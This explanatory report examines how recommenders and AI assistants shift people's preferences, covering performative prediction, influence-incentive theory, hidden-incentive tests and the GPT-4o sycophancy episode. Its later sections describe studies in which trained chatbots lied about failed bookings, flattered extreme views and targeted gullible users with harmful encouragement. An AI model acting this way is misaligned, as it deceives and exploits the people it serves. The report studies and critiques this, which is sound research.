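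Retraining can settle on a model that does not have the lowest possible error, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In a dinner version of that example, a service forecasts that a customer will want meat with probability 0.5 + θ at weekends and 0.5 − θ on weekdays. The actual probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ at weekends and 0.3 − 0.2θ on weekdays. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the weekend forecast of 75% matches the share who want meat and the average squared error is 0.1875.

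The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It forecasts meat on 83% of weekend evenings although people want it on only 77%, and its squared error is 0.1833. The exaggerated forecast makes people's choices more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can reduce its performative risk. It can learn, by fitting people's current behaviour, or steer people towards behaviour that it predicts better. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one increases the error on existing behaviour by about 0.007, but the resulting change in behaviour reduces the error by about 0.011.

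Ordinary retraining would not find the exaggerated forecast, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. To find it, a developer would have to try different models and compare how people respond to each. Optimality is also harder to confirm than stability. A developer can test for stability by fitting a new model to current data and checking whether it does better, but testing for optimality requires knowing how people would behave under models the service has never deployed.

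When people respond only weakly to a model, the choice between the stable and the optimal model matters less. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is reassuring about accuracy, but it doesn't measure how far either model has moved people. In the one-number example, the stable and optimal models are both at 4, when taste would otherwise have been 2.

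Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic theory assumes people have no memory, so they respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. If the dinner service switched off its suggestions, average taste would return to 2 at once. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) considers the more realistic case of music playlists, where a listener's behaviour depends on every set of recommendations so far. It proves that a broad class of learning algorithms still produces a stable sequence of models, whatever form that dependence takes. A sequence is stable if no single fixed model would have done better on the data the sequence generated.

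Memory can make the end point depend on the starting point. In the equation for mere exposure that Curmei and colleagues use, a preference moves part of the way towards each item a person sees and has no tendency to return to its earlier value. If a service shows a customer dishes that exactly match her current taste, that taste does not change, whether its value is 2 or 9. Every taste is then stable, and hers may result from whatever the service happened to show her in the first few months.

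### Can a developer find the model's effect in the records?

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies cases in which predictions change only the outcome Y, not the inputs X. The service's own prediction is then a hidden context, an unrecorded influence on the outcome. Whenever the service deploys a new model, people with the same inputs may receive different predictions than before and respond differently, which looks to the developer like concept drift.

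The predictions are easy to record, unlike the customers' lunches, but records alone are not enough. If a model always makes the same prediction for the same inputs, the data never show how similar customers behave under a different one. The developer then cannot tell whether people order curry on Fridays because they like it that day or because the app predicted they would. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that random variation in the predictions solves this problem. Predictions that take only a few values can also help, because two nearly identical customers may fall on opposite sides of a cut-off and receive different predictions.

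iFood occasionally shows its customers random pairs, which provide some variation of this kind. They remove the effect of tonight's ranking on tonight's order. But months of ordinary suggestions may have already shaped a customer's taste, and to measure that effect the service would have to vary what different people see over months.

Hardt describes a way to estimate a model's influence without an experiment, provided nothing else changes. In the dinner example, the first three models are 0, 2 and 3. The estimate rose by 2 and then by half as much, so the feedback strength is 1/2. Subtracting the model's contribution shows that the taste would be 2 without the service. The developer can then calculate the stable point, 4, without retraining again.

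This calculation fails when something other than the suggestions changes people's tastes. Suppose the suggestions have no effect at all, and average taste was 2 in the first round and 3 in the second because a television series made Sichuan food fashionable. The first three models would again be 0, 2 and 3, so the calculation would still return a feedback strength of 1/2 and an uninfluenced taste of 2, when the correct figures are 0 and 3. Hardt notes that the ratio of successive changes no longer isolates the feedback when the stable signal moves too. Comparing customers who see different suggestions in the same month can isolate the effect of the suggestions, because the television series reaches both groups.

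New customers are another possible comparison, but Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, explain why they can also cause problems. A service trains its model on existing users, then applies it to everyone who might join. If only the existing users have moved to a taste of 4, the model will be right about them and wrong by 2 about a newcomer. In the worst case the paper analyses, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The paper finds a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

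### Outside change and model-caused change together

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both kinds of change into one formula. In round t the data come from

D_t(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αP_t.

The model affects a share 1 − α of the data. The remaining share α comes from a distribution P_t, which may change, but not because of the model.

Suppose half of the customers order through the app, and their average taste is 2 + 1.2θ. The other half order by telephone, never see a suggestion and have an average taste of 2. The overall average is 0.5(2 + 1.2θ) + 0.5 × 2 = 2 + 0.6θ. Retraining diverged with app customers alone, but it converges with this mix because the condition on sensitivity is now (1 − α)ε < γ/β, and 0.5 × 1.2 is less than 1. The estimate converges to 5, which is the correct overall average but is 3 too high for telephone customers, whose average taste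 is still 2, and 3 too low for app customers, whose average has reached 8.

The telephone customers, the unaffected half, steady the process, but their taste may also change. If it rises by 0.1 a month, the overall average would rise by 0.05 a month without feedback, and a model retrained monthly would be 0.05 behind. With feedback, each increase in the estimate raises the app customers' taste, which raises the estimate again. The stable point therefore rises by 0.125 a month, and the retrained model ends up about 0.31 behind it. If the telephone customers' taste rises by only 0.01 a month, the model ends up about 0.03 behind.

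Lee and Zrnic's general result has the same structure. They define regret as the model's total excess loss over many rounds, compared with the stable model of each round. For repeated retraining it is at most

L/(1 − c) × (initial distance from the stable point + total distance the stable point travels).

Here L is an upper bound on how fast the performative risk changes with θ, and c is (1 − α)εβ/γ, using the smallest α in any round. In the example, c is 0.6, so 1/(1 − c) is 2.5. The model's lag is also 2.5 times the distance the stable point moves each month.

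Drift adds little to the bound if it is slow and much more if it is fast. The bound depends on the total distance that preferences move, so a taste that rises by 0.1 one month and falls by 0.1 the next adds as much to the bound as one that rises by 0.1 every month, even though the first is back where it started after a year. Retraining on the latest data works badly when taste alternates like this, because each new model is deployed just as taste reverses.

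The bound also implies that a large share of data unaffected by the model can either lower or raise regret. Lee and Zrnic tested this in a simulation based on credit records of 30,000 people, in which borrowers adjusted some of their features to improve their scores. A larger share of unaffected data reduced regret when the distribution of that data stayed fixed, and increased it when the distribution jumped at random every round. The borrowers' responses came from a formula, so the simulation tests the theory but doesn't show how strongly real borrowers react. A model can also have low regret and still influence people a lot, because the stable model it is compared with influences them too. For instance, a service at 5 in the example above has zero regret.

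### An assistant that is always slightly behind

Lee and Zrnic's mixture divides the data into a part that responds to the model and a part that doesn't. A person who talks to an AI assistant every day is subject to both influences at once. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with three quantities. V is what the user values, M is the assistant's model of V, and E is the set of values that would serve the user best in the current social environment. On a single scale,

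change in V per step = k(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M per step = λ(V − M).

The user learns from experience, which pulls her values towards E at rate w. The assistant learns about her values at rate λ and pulls them towards its estimate of them at rate k. That estimate is an average of her past values, so the assistant always pulls her towards what she used to value.

Now let E move at a constant speed v. After a while V and M move at the same speed, each some distance behind. For M to move at speed v, the second equation requires λ(V − M) = v, so the gap between user and assistant is

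V − M = v/λ.

Putting this into the first equation gives v = −kv/λ + w(E − V), so the user's lag behind the environment is

E − V = v(λ + k)/(λw).

Tomašev and colleagues' default values are a drift v of 0.002 per step, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The gap between user and assistant is 0.002/0.1 = 0.02. The user lags her environment by 0.002 × 0.2/0.005 = 0.08, compared with 0.002/0.05 = 0.04 if the assistant had no influence. The assistant's influence therefore doubles the user's distance from her environment, even though the assistant stays very close to her.

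The table shows what happens at other levels of influence. The last column comes from solving the same equations for a single sudden change in E.

| Influence k | User behind environment | Assistant behind environment | Gap between user and assistant | Steps for the user to make up half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 39 |
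| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 80 |

The gap between user and assistant is the same in every row because k does not appear in its formula. A stronger pull holds the user back, and the assistant follows her, so it falls back by the same amount. A developer or user who checked whether the assistant understood its user would therefore get the same good result at every level of influence. In the model, the probability that she uses the assistant depends only on this gap, and it is about 99.8% with the default settings. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap because close agreement keeps usage high even when both user and assistant have stopped tracking their surroundings closely.

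The user's lag depends strongly on two settings. If the assistant learns five times as fast (λ = 0.5), her lag falls from 0.08 to 0.048. A faster learner would also pick up more noise, as a short averaging window does, but these equations leave that out. If half of what the user learns about the world reaches her through the assistant, coloured by its model of her, her lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18, while the gap between her and the assistant stays at 0.02.

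Tomašev and colleagues describe the slow response as value lock-in. In a simulation with a very large sudden change, users with k = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with k = 0.5 were still far from the new environment when the run ended 120 steps later. This fits the equations above, which leave 6% of the distance after 120 steps for k = 0.1 and 37% for k = 0.5. They also prove that, with positive rates, every such disturbance eventually dies away, so lock-in in this model means a long delay before users catch up.

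Institutions may themselves follow what people value. In an extension of the model, E drifts on its own but also moves towards the population's average values. If it moves towards them at a rate of 0.05, then under the default settings people and institutions both move at one third of the speed of the outside drift, compared with one half if the assistant had no influence. People and institutions slow each other down, and the assistants slow both further. The user's lag is now only about 0.027, because a slower environment is easier to keep up with, so someone who measured only the distance between people and their institutions would see an improvement.

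#### What the assumptions build in

The model assumes that E is the right place to be. The harm done by a pull towards the past follows almost immediately from this assumption, and the proof that more influence always means a larger error also depends on it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society can drift in a bad direction, for example towards weaker protection of human rights, and that an attachment to earlier values could then protect people, but the equations would count that protection as error.

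The parameter k is also called "alignment strength", on the assumption that people trust a more faithful assistant more and so adopt more of its outlook. But an assistant could carry out requests faithfully without changing its user's outlook, in which case k would be zero and the user's lag would be 0.04. The result is better evidence against an assistant that has strong influence and an outdated picture of its user than against one that represents her accurately.

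The remaining assumptions are simplifications: every user has an assistant, all assistants share the same settings, and values move in straight lines towards whatever pulls them. Nobody measured k, λ or w in real people, so the 0.08 figure has no unit that can be compared with survey results. One proposed remedy is to weaken the assistant's influence whenever its user is far from E. It would need an estimate of E, and getting a reliable one is a much harder problem than the one the remedy addresses.

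### When many people consult the same model

Feedback can also involve many users at once. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a language model learns from its users' opinions and the users then treat its answers as independent advice. Their mathematical model concerns beliefs about a matter of fact. Each person makes noisy observations, reports a belief to the AI and receives a pooled belief in return. The pooled belief already includes her own, but she counts it as new evidence, becomes more confident and reports that greater confidence in the next round.

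Suppose there are n users, the AI gives each user's report a weight of a, and each user gives the AI's answer a weight of b. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

n × a × b > 1,

the group almost surely fails to converge on the truth. Below that threshold, and exactly at it, the group does converge. With 100 users and weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 2. Above the threshold, confidence multiplies from round to round while fresh observations add only a fixed amount, so errors made early on soon outweigh anything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues consider the condition fairly weak, since weights just above 0.1 are enough for 100 users. They also concede that people may give each voice less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and the AI's own sources of knowledge work against the effect.

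The researchers then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each holding an opinion taken from an online debating forum, and one more copy acting as an authority. The authority read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the others revised theirs according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. After 200 rounds, the opinions had gathered near one extreme on each of four topics. Some convergence is unsurprising, because the copies were told to trust the authority and received no new evidence that might have made their opinions diverge. The drift towards extremes is more interesting, because one would expect pooling alone to move opinions towards the middle.

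Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over a year, through a website that recorded them. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

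On the main measure, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend still bent downwards at all three version changes for which Qiu and colleagues had data, though other measures of variety gave less consistent results for one of the three. They also followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for time, language and other differences. In that analysis, the estimated effect of version changes was towards less variety on all six measures, but it was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

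A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways besides the date of its training data. It may be better at some tasks, so people may use it for those tasks more often. Messages can also become less varied because users learn which requests work, even if nobody's values change. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops" and recommend randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others.

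## Does training reward a system for changing what people want?

A dinner service that retrains on its latest orders can shift its customers' tastes without gaining anything from the shift. But if its developers train it to maximise the total of a customer's ratings over a whole season, changing her tastes can raise that total. Suppose a customer loves Ethiopian food, which only two restaurants near her serve, and rates her dinners 3 out of 5 on average. If she loved burgers, she would have forty restaurants to choose from and would rate her dinners 5. Ten evenings of burgers would change her taste, but she would rate each of those dinners 1. Compared with continuing to serve her Ethiopian food, the service would lose 2 points an evening for ten evenings and then gain 2 points an evening for as long as she stayed. The two plans would have equal totals after 20 evenings. After 90, the burger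 plan would have earned 410 points and the Ethiopian plan 270.

The developers wanted her to enjoy her dinners, but the total goes up whether the food suits her better or she becomes easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some preferences are worth more to a recommender than others. More content may exist to satisfy them, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. A recommender can also gain by changing who its users are. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system can predict clicks more accurately if hard-to-predict users leave.

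### A decision process in which the person can change

The usual mathematical model of such training is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next, and one fixed reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

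In the 2024 paper that introduced the therapy chatbot and Alice's request for healthy food, Carroll and colleagues let the person change as well as the world. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process consists of

(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ).

S is the set of states of the world and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of conditions the person can be in, and each condition θ has its own reward function. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in condition θ gives to action a when it leads from state s to state s′. The transition rule T gives the probability of the next state and the next condition together:

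T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

The action a_t therefore affects both the state s and the preferences θ. In the dinner example, s could be the evening's menu, a the dish listed first, and θ the customer's tastes. Eating a burger tonight feeds her and makes her slightly fonder of burgers.

Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state". It includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn rewards from people's judgments cannot cleanly separate the three. A lie that makes someone satisfied with bad service would change θ even if her preferences stayed the same. An experiment can therefore show that a system influences θ without showing that it changes anyone's preferences.

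Once a person has several possible reward functions, the developer has to decide which of them scores each step. Under real-time reward, the person as she is at that moment does the scoring:

U_RT = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed over the steps t = 0 to H − 1,

where H is the horizon. A recommender trained to maximise total clicks uses roughly this objective, since each click comes from the user in her condition at the time. (A developer could instead let her first or last condition score everything, which causes other problems.)

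### Influence compared with what?

People change anyway, so a definition of influence needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy that does nothing at every step. The natural evolution is the distribution of the sequence θ_0, θ_1, … under inaction. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution:

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | policy) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction).

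An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. If even one optimal policy lets the person's preferences change as they would without the system, there is no incentive, because a system could reach the objective's maximum without influencing anyone.

This definition doesn't require the system to intend anything, or even to gain reward from the change. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happens to alter people's preferences. By this definition the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the altered preferences don't increase the reward. Other researchers use the term only when the change in the person helps to raise the reward. The wider definition covers harmful side effects, but it uses "incentive" in a weaker sense than the word suggests.

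Inaction can also be hard to identify. A news feed has to show something, and a feed sorted by date may shape its readers differently from one sorted by popularity. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. In one example from 2024, they treated ordinary news as inaction and acknowledged that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. A developer who chooses a different baseline may reach a different conclusion about whether a system influences people at all.

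### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from the 2024 paper, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural condition. Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural condition and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist.

To compare policies, one also needs Bob's scores for inaction. An appendix supplies them through a second example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Putting Bob in Diana's place, the totals under real-time reward are:

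| Steps | Total if the system always does nothing | Total if it influences Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three or more steps, the policy that earns the most reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one, although he objected at the start.

With the same numbers, the system has an incentive to get Diana off the couch, which many people would welcome. So an incentive to influence someone is not in itself evidence that the influence would be bad.

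The result does depend on the scores. If Bob the conspiracy theorist scored the material at only 20, influence would not increase the total reward until the 13th step, and at 10 it never would. The result also depends on adding scores from different conditions as if they used the same scale. This can go badly wrong, as in an example from an appendix to the 2024 paper. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original condition, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the altered one. She prefers to be left alone in both conditions, by the same margin. But each act of influence lowers the current step's score by 5 points and raises the next step's by 20, because it puts her in the condition in which she scores everything higher. The best policy under real-time reward is therefore to influence her at every step except the last.

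### The theorem on long horizons

Bob's case suggests that, in general, a system gets more reward by influencing a person if the changed person is more satisfied and the horizon is long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the outcome of each action is certain. In these problems, the person has only two possible conditions, the original one and one that the system can bring about by taking a particular action in a state it can reach. Once changed, she cannot change back.

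Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state s and condition θ. Let s′ be the state just after the act of influence. The theorem states that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_changed) − max r̄(π₀, s_0, θ_original) > ε,

where ε is positive and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never changes the person, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

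In the proof, reaching the changed condition takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. From then on, the system averages over ε more reward per step than it could have by leaving her alone, so over a long enough horizon the gain exceeds the loss. In the dinner example, the system loses 20 points and then gains 2 points an evening, so it recovers the loss in ten evenings.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system stops influencing him. Influencing him still increases total reward because the system never needs to stop. A customer's taste for burgers would probably fade more slowly than Bob's beliefs do, but it wouldn't last forever, and the service would have to include the cost of maintaining it. The theorem also doesn't establish how long a horizon is long enough, or whether any real service meets its main condition, which is that people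 are more satisfied after their tastes change.

### Why looking only one step ahead doesn't remove the incentive

An obvious remedy is to shorten the system's horizon. A system with a horizon of one step has no reason to give up 100 points now for Bob's approval later. Shortening the horizon also rules out any influence that takes several steps, but it can make other kinds of influence optimal.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. A misleading headline gets more engagement now but makes the reader distrust the site afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting reader is worth 8 points if shown clickbait and 5 if shown ordinary news, while a disillusioned reader is worth 1 point at most. A system that maximizes only its next score shows her clickbait, because 8 is more than 5, and then gets 1 point a step. Over ten steps it gets 17 points, while ordinary news would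 have gotten 50. A system that planned for all ten steps would show her ordinary news until the last step, then clickbait, because losing her trust could no longer lower its score.

The reader's distrust lowers the one-step system's reward. The system still has an influence incentive in the sense defined above, because its only optimal action changes the reader. A one-step objective does not count an action's later effects, whether harmful or useful.

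YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. They warn that a longer horizon could reward another kind of influence, such as getting users addicted, which a one-step system could not have discovered. When they wrote, it was an open question whether commercial recommenders learn such strategies.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose by predicted watch time for the whole session. Suppose the dinner service similarly predicts, for each dish it could show tonight, how much the customer will spend over the next year, and shows the dish with the highest prediction. The service makes no plan, but its records of yearly spending come from customers who kept getting suggestions from earlier versions of the model. Its predictions therefore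 include the effects of those later suggestions, some of which work by changing tastes. When the service retrains, it picks dishes that lead to slightly more spending over the year, and the next round of records reflects that improved policy.

Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle amounts to policy iteration, a standard procedure for finding the best long-run policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the cycle converges to the policy that long-horizon training would find. The system's effective horizon is then the longest period that its measure of success covers, here a year. Accurate year-long predictions are hard to make, and customers and menus keep changing, so a real service might never get close to that policy. But a developer can't rule out long-run influence just because the program picks one dish at a time.

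### Does a system find what would pay?

The argument so far concerns which policy would be best. A trained system may never find that policy, so critics can fairly object that an incentive need not affect what the system does. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and hidden from one that would not. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

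Bob's example shows how an incentive can go unpursued. Suppose a system can't tell which condition Bob is in and influences him with the same probability p at every step, while training adjusts p a little at a time. Bob is then a conspiracy theorist with probability p, and the average reward per step is

310p² − 220p + 10.

This is 10 when p is 0, falls to its lowest point at about p = 0.35, and rises to 100 when p is 1. A system that starts below that lowest point will learn to leave Bob alone, because each small increase in p makes its results worse. This protects Bob less if the system can tell from his clicks which condition he is in. After he ends up in the influenced condition a few times by accident, the system can learn that showing him more of the same yields 100 there, and then that the first −100 is worth accepting.

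Krueger and colleagues built simple tests of whether a learner picks up an incentive that its designers meant to keep hidden. In one test, the learner predicts two targets that each vary randomly around zero, so the right prediction for both is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one target makes the other less variable at the next step, and therefore easier to predict. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this wrong prediction now to reduce its errors later.

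The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but cooperating adds a whole point to the next one. Cooperation represents influence here because it gives up some reward now for a better situation later. The researchers trained learners to maximise only the current reward, so a learner passes the test if it defects.

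With ordinary training, learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning a learner's settings. It trains many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Large populations often failed the tests, even though the reward was unchanged. A copy that happened to cooperate repeatedly ended up in a better situation, so it scored well and spread, although its own training counted only the current step.

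Some learners failed even without a population. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, a Q-learner set to maximize only the current step's reward went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last action, so it usually cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. Its averages therefore didn't reflect the half-point advantage of defecting.

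These tests are deliberately artificial, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article at the top of the page increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often when the top article interested them more. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. In 20 paired trials, population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and by more.

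A more accurate recommender might change users' interests more simply because it is more accurate, so it is more informative to compare training methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training changed interests less than ordinary training did below 60% accuracy, and more above it. The researchers had built the site so that recommendations would change interests under either method. Their finding is that switching to population-based training increased the change, but only for recommenders that were already fairly accurate.

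They also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner makes a sacrifice, it therefore improves the next learner's situation instead of its own. Context swapping reduced failures in the simple tests to near the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations, but it did not work well on the simulated news site.

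### A recommender that moves its users

The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues compared a one-step recommender with one trained over a long horizon. The simulated users' preferences were points on a circle, and all users started near the same point. At each step, a user saw a list of items, chose one, and shifted her preferences towards those she expected the system to satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users choose less randomly in two other regions of the circle. Users there were more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those regions.

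The researchers scored what users chose in three ways: by their preferences at the time, by their preferences at the start, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The totals, averaged over 1,000 runs, were:

| Preferences used for scoring | One-step system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
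| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system scored highest when users' choices were judged by the preferences they had at the time, which is the score it was trained to maximise. Judged by the users' original preferences, those choices were worth nothing. The one-step system pushed users towards the same region, but less strongly. The system in the last column was also trained on the other two scores. It did well on them, as expected, but its engagement score was about 2.2 points below the long-horizon system's 7.49.

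The researchers also tested whether a developer could have anticipated the shift before deployment. They trained a model of the users on 7,500 recorded runs containing only what the users had seen and chosen. For the unpenalised long-horizon system, the user model estimated a total of 1.28, measured by users' original preferences, when the true figure was −0.08. It underestimated the damage but still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one.

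Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' preferences. Their experiment shows that standard training methods can teach a system to do this when it is possible and increases the system's reward. The experiment does not estimate how often real services offer the opportunity, and the rule for how the simulated users' preferences changed came from economic theory, not from measurements of people using a recommender.

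### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The people who give a language model feedback are often the ones it has just been talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama 3, an open 8-billion-parameter language model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot held conversations with a second language model playing the users, which gave especially good conversations a thumbs-up and especially bad ones a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on those labels. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, and each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

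Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who described a temptation, such as drug use, and who rewarded encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It agreed with political views, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks and made them more likely to go ahead.

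Most of these results show systems exploiting preferences people already had. The tempted users and the users with extreme political views already wanted encouragement. The false booking confirmation changed a belief, which counts as a change in θ, but it didn't change what anyone wanted. The undecided users come closest to an example of changed preferences, because the chatbot changed what they did and their experience then affected later ratings. But the researchers wrote the simulation so that people who took the harmful action enjoyed it, and they concede that this is unrealistic.

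The chatbot also learned which users to exploit. In the therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users responsive to harmful encouragement and gave them background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot gave those users harmful encouragement and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, this chatbot scored about the same as the original model, so a developer who looked only at average behaviour would probably miss the problem. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

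Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

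The chatbot's stated reasons were little help in detecting any of this. When the researchers had a trained version write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

All the users were simulated by language models following instructions. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful answers. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where influence should in theory earn more reward. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective. That prediction is reasonable, but the experiment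 provides no evidence of a language model gradually reshaping someone's preferences over a long conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, described near the beginning of this report, to real users. In its first statement, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

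In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI described the added thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal as one of several changes, which also included the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's user trial before release had the same weakness as the training, because it was judged by users' ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the model. Someone who enjoys flattery will rate a flattering model highly and prefer it in comparisons, and may also use it more. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy.

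The episode is good evidence that short-term approval can push a widely used model toward behavior its makers reject, even when approval is only one signal among several. It resembles the clickbait example, in which an answer scores well immediately but does harm later. It is also consistent with the simulated experiments, although OpenAI changed several things at the same time and can't say how much the ratings contributed.

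A model that flatters people who like flattery is serving a preference they already have, so the flattery is not evidence that anyone's preferences changed. To show a change, OpenAI would have had to measure what users wanted before and after they used the new version, and compare any change with that in people who kept the old one. The trial before release created these two groups, but OpenAI reports no such measurement.

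### When a system has not acted on its incentive

Krueger and colleagues argue that a system that shows no sign of manipulating anyone may be behaving well only because its training method has failed to find a strategy that would earn more reward. Its good behaviour is therefore not enough reason for a developer to dismiss the theory, especially since developers constantly work to make training methods better at finding such strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma test, a routine change to how the learners were tuned altered their behaviour. An engineer could make such a change to improve accuracy without considering users' preferences.

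This reply gives a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely any particular system is to learn to act on the incentive. A developer could look for evidence by repeating the comparison from the simulated news site with two versions of a system that predict equally well but were trained differently. If users' preferences change more under one version, better predictions can't explain the difference. On a real service, the developer would have to assign users to the versions at random and measure their preferences separately from their clicks, because both versions have learned to produce clicks.

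Hiding the incentive would not stop the system from changing people, since ordinary retraining can do that even without an incentive. It also would not give the system an incentive to keep their preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument or new evidence.

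## Do deployed systems change what people want?

Simulated users change their tastes because someone wrote a rule that makes them. Real people can object, get bored or pay no attention, so only experiments on real people can show whether a recommender or chatbot changes them. Researchers have published several large experiments since 2025, but most measured behaviour or opinions, and very few measured preferences.

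Suppose the dinner service puts burgers at the top of a customer's list for three months, and she orders more of them. Her behaviour has changed, but her preferences may not have. If she now says that burgers are healthier than she used to think, her opinion has changed. To show a lasting change in preference, a researcher would have to find that she ranks burgers above curry on a menu the service did not create, and still does so months after the service stopped promoting them.

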